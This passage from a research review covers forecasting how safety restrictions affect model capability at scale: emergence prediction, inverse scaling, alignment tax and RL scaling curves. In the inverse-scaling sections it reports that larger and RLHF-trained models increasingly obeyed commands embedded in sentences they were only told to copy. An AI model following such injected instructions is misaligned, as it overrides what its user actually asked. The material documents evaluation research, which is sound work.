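- B is the score at chance, and A is how fast accuracy rises once the loss is below the threshold.
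- k, α and C describe how the threshold moves as D grows.

The researchers finetuned 6 to 9 checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on random subsets of the task data and fitted all five constants at once. To predict the threshold for models without finetuning, they then set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, which is 5 for MMLU. This step is an extrapolation, because the smallest useful subsets often had a few hundred examples.

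The researchers checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which do gain the abilities during training. The table shows the prediction errors, measured in pretraining loss. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The last column gives the longest compute lead at which a prediction still had an error of at most 0.1. The researchers found this lead by leaving out later checkpoints. On GSM8K, one prediction with a shorter lead had an error slightly above 0.1.

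| Task | Error with all the data | Error without the last checkpoint | Error with one random subset per size (two draws) | Compute lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.244 or 0.073 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.006 or 0.026 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.179 or 0.034 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.557 or 0.035 | 1.9 times |

The predictions are good when they use all the data, but some are fragile. Removing one checkpoint ruins the CommonsenseQA prediction, as does an unlucky sample of finetuning examples.

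An error of 0.1 in the threshold loss also means a large error in compute. If the threshold lies 0.5 above the irreducible loss and the compute exponent is 0.15, a threshold 0.1 lower takes 4.4 times the compute to reach, which is as much as the method's longest lead. Under the same assumptions, the MMLU error of 0.041 would correspond to a factor of about 1.8.

The short lead makes the method less useful for comparisons between small models. To forecast an ability that appears at 10^25 FLOPs, a developer would need models trained with about 2.5·10^24, which most people would not call small. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their lead is far shorter than the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported for GPT-4, though OpenAI was forecasting abilities that smaller models already showed.

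They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them on the first attempt. They used the fitted law to estimate that the threshold was about 0.15 below that model's loss, and that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

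### Comparing two recipes after finetuning

To compare a restricted and an unrestricted recipe, the developer needs each one's onset, the amount of compute at which its models reach the loss threshold. The procedure is:

1. Pretrain both models and save at least six checkpoints of each, spread over training.
2. Measure every checkpoint's loss on the same held-out text.
3. Finetune every checkpoint on the same task data, in several amounts, with at least two random subsets of each amount.
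4. Fit the law separately for each recipe and read off the threshold for an ordinary prompt.
5. Convert each threshold into compute using that recipe's own scaling law.

The last step matters because a recipe can have an easier threshold and still take more compute to reach it.

Snell and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text. They measured loss on C4 and predicted the MMLU thresholds from the 3-billion-parameter models alone. They predicted 2.254 for version 1 and 2.311 for version 2, and the true values were 2.226 and 2.318. The method therefore correctly identified which version gains the ability at a higher loss, but it predicted a gap of 0.057 when the true gap was 0.092. The two versions also used different tokenizers, so their losses per token are not strictly comparable.

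Finetuning biases the comparison if it restores what the restriction removed. For example, if a filter removes a subject and the finetuning examples are questions about that subject, the restricted model has more to learn from them than the unrestricted model, so its threshold moves further. The table gives invented thresholds for the two recipes. The bottom row is extrapolated from the other two using α = 1.

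| Finetuning examples | Threshold, unrestricted | Threshold, restricted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 0.02 |
| 250 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 (ordinary prompt) | 1.86 | 1.65 | 0.21 |

A developer who compared the models only after finetuning on 4,000 examples would miss nearly all of the difference. The fitted law can in principle recover it, but only if the same smooth curve holds whether finetuning teaches the model new facts or brings out knowledge it already has. Snell and colleagues suggest both as possible reasons why finetuning moves the threshold, but they do not know the cause. They also warn that the law may not transfer to very different architectures, because their models differed mainly in size and amount of training text.

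The finetuned comparison is also arguably the fairer one. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study models whose developers used knowledge of the tests to choose training data, which is legitimate but makes scores hard to compare. They adjust for this by finetuning every model on the same task data before testing it. Newer models had scored higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same compute, but after the adjustment both groups followed the same scaling law. Accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller scale, consistent with the shift Snell and colleagues measured.

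If a filter happens to remove a lot of exam-style text, the restricted model may do worse on exams only because the format is unfamiliar. A little finetuning would fix that, and few people would count the lower score as a serious loss of capability. But if the filter removed the facts being tested, finetuning on them would undo the restriction, and the finetuned score would be a poor measure of the model the developer plans to release. It makes sense to report the gap both with and without finetuning.

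### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model that fails a question on its first attempt may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure such rates with a method they call PassUntil. The model generates random answers to a question, and a program checks each one. Sampling stops after r correct answers, where r is 1 or 2. If that took K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They cap K, at 100,000 or lower, so that sampling ends even if the model never answers correctly.

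At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, and about one time in twenty it takes more than 30,000. If a model had this pass rate on every problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and attempted each one once, it would fail all of them more than 98% of the time.

Comparing two models takes more samples. If the restriction halves the pass rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the difference reaches two standard errors with about 17 successes per model, or roughly 170,000 attempts for the unrestricted model and 340,000 for the restricted one. Detecting a 10% reduction takes about 720 successes per model, which means over 7 million attempts each. This is still practical for very small models. The smallest one in the paper has 36 million parameters, and generating 7 million 100-token answers with it would take about a third of its training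 compute.

With r = 1, the average of r/K is far too high at low pass rates, because a few lucky early successes produce very large values. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about 9 in 10,000. The bias also shrinks the estimated ratio between two models' pass rates. Estimating the pass rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1), with r at least 2, removes the bias as long as sampling rarely hits the cap.

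### From tiny pass rates to an onset

Hu and colleagues derive a law for the pass rate from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on a correct answer falls towards zero as a power of model size N, then

pass rate = e^(−c · N^(−α))

so log(−log(pass rate)) is a straight line when plotted against log N. They trained models of seven sizes, fitted the law to the six from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Their best-known result is a prediction for HumanEval that was off by only 0.05%. That was the best of four. The other three, made with the same version of the method, were off by about 2%, 3% and 19%. The largest model also took only about 2.5 times the compute of the next largest, so this was a short extrapolation.

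The accurate predictions came from fitting each question separately. The pass rate on one HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters. Models below 0.5 billion parameters never solved another problem, and its pass rate was only 0.8% at 1.5 billion. Averaging the two mostly reflects the easier problem. For questions with too few successes to fit, the researchers estimated the pass rate from the loss on the correct answer.

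A developer can compare two recipes by fitting c and α for each and solving for the model size at which the pass rate reaches a chosen level. Suppose the small unrestricted model passes 1 time in 10,000, the small restricted model passes 1 time in 20,000, and α is 0.3 for both. The unrestricted recipe reaches a 10% pass rate at about 102 times the small model's size and the restricted recipe at about 129 times, so the restricted model must be 27% larger. That takes about 62% more compute if training text grows in step with model size. At the size where the unrestricted model passes 10% of the time, the restricted one passes 8.4% of the time. A restriction that halves the pass rate in tiny models can therefore lower it only modestly at the target scale.

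This calculation assumes that both models would reach a pass rate of 100% with enough scale. A model that has never read about a subject may never reach it, in which case the law would underestimate how much the restriction reduces performance.

Hu and colleagues also found abilities that grow faster than the law predicts. On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt, larger models did better than a straight line through the smaller models' plotted results would suggest. They propose that a model contains more than one mechanism for solving the task, and that a mechanism that is weak in small models but improves faster eventually becomes the main one. They tested this only by showing that a curve based on it fits the data well. If they are right, a restriction could damage the mechanism that large models use while leaving the small models' mechanism intact,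 and no amount of sampling from small models would reveal the damage.

Chance successes can hide real differences too. PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, where random answers are right a quarter of the time. Accidental successes can also mislead on open questions. In a task that asks for a film title from a row of emoji, the researchers removed 9 of 50 questions because the titles were common words, such as "it", which small models wrote by accident about as often as large ones. A restriction that changes a model's writing style could change how often such accidents happen, so the developer should look at the successful answers as well as count them.

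### Loss on individual answers

On a multiple-choice test, guessing hides the small differences between weak models. The developer can instead give each model the question with the correct answer and record its loss on the answer, which takes one pass through the model and no sampling.

Khaddaj and colleagues found that these losses can be informative even when accuracy is not. On HellaSwag and on COPA, where a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, some of the small models in their ten-dataset comparison did no better than random guessing. Their losses still closely tracked those of the large models, which scored well above chance. On most individual HellaSwag questions, the small and large models' losses also rose and fell together as the training data changed. The match was weaker on individual questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, so a small model may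 not show which questions a filter will affect.

A smaller experiment with image classifiers comes closer to filtering. The researchers picked four test images and trained networks after removing different sets of examples from the training data, such as those most similar to the test image or up to three-quarters of its class. For each image, the classification margins of a small network and one with about 64 times as many parameters were roughly linearly related across the removals. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only four images, and recognizing a picture may depend on training data in a simpler way than answering a question does.

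When comparing a restricted and an unrestricted model, the developer should subtract their losses question by question. Suppose answer losses vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1.5, but the difference between the two models varies with a standard deviation of only 0.3. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.01. If each model answered its own set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.07.

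To find an onset, the developer also needs to know the answer loss at which accuracy rises above chance. If earlier, larger models have already passed the test, the developer can take this value from their results and extend each recipe's answer-loss curve to it. The comparison is biased if the restriction also changes the probability of the wrong options, because the restricted model's accuracy may then rise above chance at a different answer loss. If no model has the ability yet, the value is unknown, and the developer learns only which recipe is ahead on answer loss.

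The most useful score depends on the size of the models. In the DataDecide experiments, the probability a model gave the correct answer predicted which of two datasets was better at least as well as any other score tested, at most of the small scales. Once the small models used at least about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy tended to predict better. A developer who repeats a comparison at larger sizes should therefore record both scores from the start.

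### Following an expert's solution

For a problem that takes many steps, the final answer is a small part of what a model has to get right. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model a complete solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. They record how well the model predicts each token of the solution, for example whether the token is among the model's five most probable. A model that cannot solve the problem may still predict these tokens well.

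They tested this on the 25 DataDecide datasets, using models of 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which datasets would give the best billion-parameter models. With about a hundred-thousandth of the target models' compute, their best measure ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly. Ranking the datasets by the small models' test accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well. But the researchers picked their best measure from 80 after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

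They ranked 18 finished models from six families on harder reasoning tests. The ranking by loss on general web text correlated only 0.36 with the ranking by test score, whereas a weighted combination of their measures reached 0.81 on tests not used to choose the weights. They have not shown that small models can rank training data for reasoning tasks, and a developer would need such a ranking to estimate how a data filter affects reasoning.

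The choice of expert can also bias a safety comparison. In the dataset experiment, another language model wrote the solutions. If a restriction removes text written by AI systems, the restricted model may predict text in that style less well without being worse at solving the problems. Also scoring both models on solutions by human experts would help show whether style explains the gap.

### Differences between runs

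All of these comparisons need several random seeds, because Baherwani and colleagues found that runs of the same recipe can gain an ability at very different points in training. Taking many checkpoints from one run does not average out this variation. Snell and colleagues had only one pretraining run for each model, so their uncertainty ranges do not include it.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts when each run of a small transformer will gain an ability, using an internal change known to come before it. In 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the training step of that change. Loss curves could be used to predict which runs would gain the ability sooner, but not when. A developer could compare the timing of the internal change in restricted and unrestricted runs, but this would be misleading if the restriction altered the factor of 1.19. The paper leaves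 open whether that factor depends on the architecture, and it does not claim that the method works for frontier models.

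## Checking for effects that worsen or reverse with scale

Early alignment training at Anthropic hurt small models but helped large ones, so an estimate of its effect on large models based only on small ones would have had the wrong sign. Researchers have studied such reversals most closely in ordinary abilities, where they found that a trend can hold over several orders of magnitude of compute and then reverse.

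### A contest for tasks that larger models do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Each entry included at least 300 test questions and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. Some questions might have exploited quirks of GPT-3, so the organizers also ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. Paid workers answered a sample of the questions in each winning task and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

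The contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes, and none won a first or second prize, mostly because the tasks didn't show convincingly that failing them would matter in practice. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- A memorized phrase overrides the instructions. In Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word, so that "Absence makes the heart grow" ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to choose "fonder".
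- The model imitates a bad pattern in its training text. Modus Tollens asks whether a conclusion follows: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet. It does follow, but people often get this inference wrong, and the larger models in the contest did too.
- An easier task distracts from the real one. NeQA consists of negated questions, such as what a beagle is *not* a type of. Small models guess. Larger ones connect beagles with dogs and miss the "not".
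- The worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. Every good bet in the examples wins and every bad one loses, but in the test question a bad bet wins or a good one loses. Larger models go by the outcome.

These explanations are hypotheses, and some of the curves have simpler causes. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model's accuracy falls from 100% to 0% if it merely shifts its preference from "Yes" to "No".

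### What more compute did to the trends

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about 4.5 times the training compute of Chinchilla, the highest in the original contest. Performance on six tasks fell and then recovered as the models grew, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. It improved throughout on one task and kept getting worse on only four. The table also gives GPT-4's results for the tasks where McKenzie and colleagues reported them.

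| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | U-shaped | – |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | U-shaped | Below chance |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Inverse | – |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying the command in it | Inverse | – |
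| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid inference | U-shaped | Nearly perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Inverse | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a negated question | U-shaped | – |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | U-shaped | – |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information | Inverse | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | U-shaped | 100% |
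| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after repetitive examples | Improves | Nearly perfect |

Counts from this paper can differ because it went through several versions. The first used reworded prompts, which the team later replaced with the contest's own. The fourth was the first to include data from the contest's second round, which produced seven of the eleven winners. McKenzie and colleagues say that seven tasks started to improve with PaLM, presumably the six U-shaped ones plus Repetitive Algebra. They also note that the largest PaLM model still did worse than small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA.

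Scale may not explain every change in performance. GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models got worse at Repetitive Algebra as they grew, while PaLM steadily improved, so something else about how PaLM was built or trained probably mattered. Also, with only four PaLM sizes, the evidence that performance recovers after a decline can come from a single model.

The sharpest reversal was on Hindsight Neglect. According to McKenzie and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows accuracy falling across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumping to 100% with GPT-4. Extrapolating from the first four models would have predicted a further fall. But McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models, and whether the tested version had gone through RLHF.

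Prompt Injection showed the opposite pattern. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOPs (roughly the compute needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter), then got worse in every model family. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentence at all. Somewhat larger ones could, and still larger ones were capable enough to follow the command inside it and started doing so. A developer who had only models below 10^21 FLOPs would have expected performance to keep improving.

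Scaling trends depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, the trends on the four tasks where performance had kept getting worse became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included written reasoning, performance on four tasks improved steadily with size, and PaLM models of every size did almost perfectly on Modus Tollens. Current models are trained to follow instructions and usually write out their reasoning without an example, whereas most of the contest's models had only been pretrained and had to answer at once. The contest's curves are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do on these tasks, but they are still good evidence that trends can reverse.

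### Declines during a single training run

A model can also lose an ability while it trains. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. They used the ten multiple-choice tasks from the contest and two versions of TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell during training, and fell faster in larger models, on five of the twelve tasks: both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression.

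Resisting Correction is the most useful case for anyone extrapolating from small runs. Across the Pythia models, accuracy generally rose with both size and training. Only the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse late in its training. There was no sign of this decline in the seven smaller models, which covered a hundredfold range of sizes.

In Anthropic's model family, McKenzie and colleagues saw the decline only at 52 billion parameters and not at 13 billion. Both studies had a single run per size, so chance may have moved the turning point, but there is no reason to expect two different training recipes to have the same turning point. In the largest Anthropic model, accuracy on Resisting Correction fell, recovered and fell again within one training run.

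The result of comparing a restricted and an unrestricted model can therefore depend on when in training they are compared. If the unrestricted model has just started to lose an ability and the restricted one has not, the restriction appears to help. Testing both models at several points in training takes little extra compute, because it requires no new training runs.

### Longer reasoning and longer answers

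Performance can also fall when a model of fixed size reasons for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, on tasks designed to provoke this. In one task, the models had to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code.

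The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one experiment, they asked for more or less reasoning, so a difference in accuracy is likely to come from the request. In the other, they let the model choose, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. It did not fall like this when the researchers set the length. R1's result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may simply take longer to finish when its reasoning goes wrong.

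The effect depends on the model and the task. With longer reasoning, o3 improved on tasks with distracting code, all the models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests, and results on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks changed little. Gema and colleagues conclude that model size and reasoning length cause different failures. A restriction that changes how long a model reasons could change its score without changing its knowledge, so a developer should compare the two models at several reasoning lengths.

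Long answers may also explain why large models sometimes do worse than small ones on ordinary tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five common benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with 70 billion or more. Hakim then gave those problems to three small and four large models and asked for short answers. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by only 3.1 points.

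The reversals in the title occurred in only two of the five benchmarks, and only among the problems on which small models had beaten large ones: 13 in GSM8K and 11 in the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Hakim picked the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them, so some improvement was likely under any new prompt. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because it should also have lowered the small models' scores by more than 3 points. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were below the paper's own cutoff. A test of short answers on all 1,485 problems would show whether the instruction changes the overall ranking.

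The models in Hakim's brevity experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models Gema and colleagues tested are from 2025. None of this work measures how often the frontier models of late 2026 get worse with size or longer reasoning, so it is useful to a developer for the checks it suggests.

### How a restriction can look like an improvement

On a task with inverse scaling, anything that makes a model weaker can raise its score. Wei and colleagues suggest that a distractor causes the U shape: small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and large ones can ignore it. For a question with two options, this can be written as

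accuracy = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

- t is the share of questions on which the model does the real task and gets the right answer.
- d is the share of the remaining questions on which it does the distractor task and gets the wrong answer.
- On all other questions it guesses, and is right half the time.

Now suppose that a restriction sets every model back by one size. The values below are invented.

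| Size | d, unrestricted | t, unrestricted | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, restricted | Measured cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 30% | 50% | −20 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 10% | 30% | −20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% | 10% | +30 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 40% | +50 |

The restriction does the same harm at every size, but a developer who tested models only up to size 3 would think it raised accuracy by 20 points. This differs from a crossing between recipes because the restricted model never overtakes the unrestricted one in pretraining loss.

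A developer can check for inverse scaling by looking at the unrestricted models alone. If their scores fall as they grow, a higher score for the restricted model isn't evidence that the restriction is harmless. The developer can also compare the restricted model with an earlier checkpoint of the unrestricted model that has the same loss. If the two get the same score, the restricted model's apparent advantage comes from being less well trained. This comparison is less reliable for a data filter, because models with the same loss can have different abilities.

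### The cost of early alignment training

The best evidence that a safety cost can change sign comes from two Anthropic papers. The first, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), studied a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. It measured the alignment tax by testing models with and without the prompt, at sizes of 13, 42, 197 and 810 million parameters and 2.7, 13 and 52 billion.

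On two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. The researchers think the prompt confused the smaller models. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt made performance slightly worse, by an amount that didn't depend much on model size. A developer who had measured only Lambada would have missed the reversal on the programming problems.

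Suppose a team had trained only the five models up to 2.7 billion parameters, which cover a 200-fold range of sizes, more than many small comparisons do. The smallest models can hardly write a working program, so a floor effect would probably have put their measured cost near zero, and the cost would have seemed to grow with size. Suppose the five costs were 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 percentage points (again invented numbers). A straight line through them, with the sizes treated as evenly spaced steps, predicts a cost of about 4.4 points at 52 billion parameters, but the actual model of that size improved.

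Results from one more model would have been enough to raise doubts. Anthropic trained all seven sizes on 400 billion tokens, so training the 13-billion-parameter model took just under five times as much compute as training the 2.7-billion-parameter one.

Askell and colleagues prompted the models for this test rather than retraining them, and a prompt is a much milder intervention than most training restrictions. They say that stronger interventions might worsen performance. In the second paper, Bai and colleagues found the same change of sign with RLHF. When prompts contained no worked examples, the two largest models improved on every language test except TriviaQA. RLHF also improved programming in models that had already had extra training on code.

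*The case for a negative alignment tax* is an essay that treats these results as early evidence that safety methods can make models more capable. It quotes the RLHF paper's conclusion that models below about 10 billion parameters had an alignment tax, meaning a loss of capability. A team with only those models would have reported that RLHF trades capability for safety. If the team had insisted on a method without that trade-off, it might have dropped RLHF, which every major developer later adopted.

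The gain in the large models is less impressive when compared with the best unrestricted model. It disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, which suggests that RLHF mostly taught the models to answer questions without examples and didn't add knowledge. Bai and colleagues also trained models for helpfulness alone. The performance lost to safety training is the difference between those models and the ones trained to be both helpful and harmless. Comparing the final assistant with the pretrained model combines this loss with the gain from helpfulness training.

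A commenter on the essay makes much the same objection, expecting that capabilities would not suffer, and would probably improve, if raters stopped preferring harmless answers. The authors' reply is that RLHF makes models far more useful as part of how it works, not only as a side effect. Both can be right, because the commenter compares two ways of doing RLHF, while the reply compares RLHF with no RLHF. A developer deciding whether to add a safety rule to an existing recipe needs the commenter's comparison.

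The prompt's benefit also changed with model size. Askell and colleagues found that larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. With it, toxicity seemed to fall with size, though for toxic inputs the larger reduction appeared only at about 12 billion parameters. A comparison using only small models could have suggested that the prompt hurt programming and did little for safety, when in large models it helped with both.

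### Which runs can reveal a turn

Most curves that researchers fit to costs, such as a straight line or a power law plus a constant, only rise or only fall. If all the runs lie on one side of a point where the trend reverses, such a curve can fit them very well, but a good fit is no evidence of what happens at larger sizes. In the distractor example, the unrestricted models' accuracy falls by exactly 20 points per size over the first three sizes. A line through those points would reach zero before size 4, where the real accuracy is 40%.

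Including sizes beyond the turn doesn't reveal it if the developer still fits a straight line. The best line over all five sizes rises by 9 points per size, which makes the dip at size 3 look like a bad run. The developer should plot the cost at each size before fitting anything.

The trend has a turn if the performance loss from safety restrictions is clearly higher or lower at a middle size than at both ends of the range. Detecting a turn takes at least three sizes, but with only three, a single unlucky run can produce the pattern. Testing two sizes on each side of the suspected turn, each with several seeds, makes that much less likely. If the loss at each size has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between two sizes has a standard error of 1.4, so a turn of less than about 3 points will be hard to tell from noise. The tokens per parameter, the prompt and the amount of tuning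 should follow the same rule at every size, or a change in one of them may cause the turn.

The accuracy gap between models with and without a restriction can change direction with scale even when the restriction's effect hasn't changed. Suppose that accuracy at five sizes is 0%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% without a restriction and 0%, 5%, 30%, 80% and 100% with it. The gap rises from 0 to 20 points and falls back to 0 only because small models can't do the task and large ones get everything right. A harder test might still show a gap at the largest size. Plotting both sets of scores next to the gap makes this easy to spot.

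No set of small runs can rule out a turn at larger sizes. Take any cost curve that fits the small runs, and add this term to it:

−10 / (1 + (50/s)²)

Here s is model size as a multiple of the largest small run, and the result is in percentage points. The term lowers the cost by 0.004 points at s = 1, 5 points at s = 50, and 9.9 points at s = 500. If one comparison has a standard error of 1 point, detecting the 0.004-point effect at s = 1 would take about 250,000 repetitions. With a plus sign instead of a minus, the term raises the cost by the same amounts. All three curves fit the small runs equally well, but their forecasts at s = 500 span almost 20 points.

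A developer needs evidence from outside the runs to call such a change in the trend unlikely. Good evidence would be knowing how the restriction affects the model, or having experience with similar restrictions on larger models. A smooth trend is weaker evidence, because the first four models on Hindsight Neglect also showed one.

### Whether to expect costs to shrink or grow

The argument that safety training harms capabilities less as models grow is strongest for methods that teach a model something extra. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that larger models learn more from the same amount of finetuning and are much less likely to forget what they already knew. Their preference models, which supply the reward in RLHF, also got better with size at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness, two qualities that often conflict. On this view, safe behavior is an additional skill that a large model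 can learn alongside its existing ones.

However, some evidence suggests that alignment training can make inverse scaling worse. On Resisting Correction, inverse scaling was stronger in Anthropic's RLHF models and in a version of GPT-3 finetuned on highly rated answers than in models without such training. The same two families did worst on Prompt Injection at large sizes, possibly because they were better at following instructions, including the injected ones. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a study in which RLHF gave models political biases that grew with size. A developer who looked only at average scores on standard tests would have missed these effects.

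The burden of safety restrictions could also grow with scale for more general reasons. Canale argues that the fastest-growing part of a burden eventually dominates. A constant penalty in pretraining loss delays later abilities by increasing amounts of compute, and filters on training data can become more effective with scale.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* generalizes from RLHF to safety methods that don't exist yet, and admits that this is speculative. Another commenter objects that even if safety research can make AI more useful on average, a safe version of a very powerful system can still be harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors accept the distinction. Either way, a developer can't use an average over many methods to determine how much one particular restriction reduces a model's performance.

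The kind of restriction is probably the best starting point. The Anthropic results concern methods that added examples or feedback to a model already trained on the full text. Other restrictions remove text or forbid a strategy that would earn reward, and a larger model may have gained more from the missing text or strategy. For these restrictions, a performance penalty that shrinks across small models is weaker evidence that it will keep shrinking.

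## Estimating the cost of a restriction on reinforcement learning

A restriction on reinforcement learning can slow a run down or lower the score at which it eventually levels off. These effects are easy to confuse in a short comparison, because a restriction that lowers the final score may speed up early progress. In 2025 researchers began to separate speed from final score by fitting a curve to each run, but tests in 2026 showed that many runs end too early to reveal where the score would level off.

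### Why reinforcement learning needs a different curve

Scaling laws for pretraining describe a loss that falls ever more slowly towards a floor. In reinforcement learning, developers usually track the model's pass rate on a set of problems. This rate can't exceed 1, and in many runs it levels off well below that. It tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the measured effect of a restriction depends heavily on the stage of training.

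Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, took the kind of power law that works for pretraining and fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). The power law predicted that the pass rate would approach 1.0, but the actual rate levelled off near 0.65. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same points predicted that it would level off at 0.645.

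Reinforcement learning also differs from pretraining in its training data, because pretraining text doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. In reinforcement learning, as Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, the model learns from its own attempts, so the data change as it improves. A restriction on the reward therefore affects both what the model learns from its current attempts and which attempts it makes later.

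### The sigmoid law

The curve that Khatri and colleagues use is a sigmoid:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, measured on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.
- R0 is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the RL ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, A − R0.
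- B sets how steep the rise is. With B = 1, going from 10% of the total gain to 90% takes 81 times as much compute. With B = 2 it takes 9 times as much.

If a restriction doubles Cmid and leaves A and B unchanged, the restricted model needs twice as much compute to reach any given pass rate. The restriction is then a compute multiplier like the ones in pretraining. If the restriction lowers A instead, the model can't reach some pass rates however much compute it uses.

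### What the original study found

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of its experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 1,000 problems held out for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" first compared individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some recipes became unstable after that. It then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of these runs predicted the second half well. In the largest run, a curve fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, the paper fitted a curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked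 it up to 45,000.

The evidence covers predictions at two to three times the compute used for fitting. A developer who compares two recipes for 4,000 GPU-hours and plans a 100,000 GPU-hour run is extrapolating by a factor of 25.

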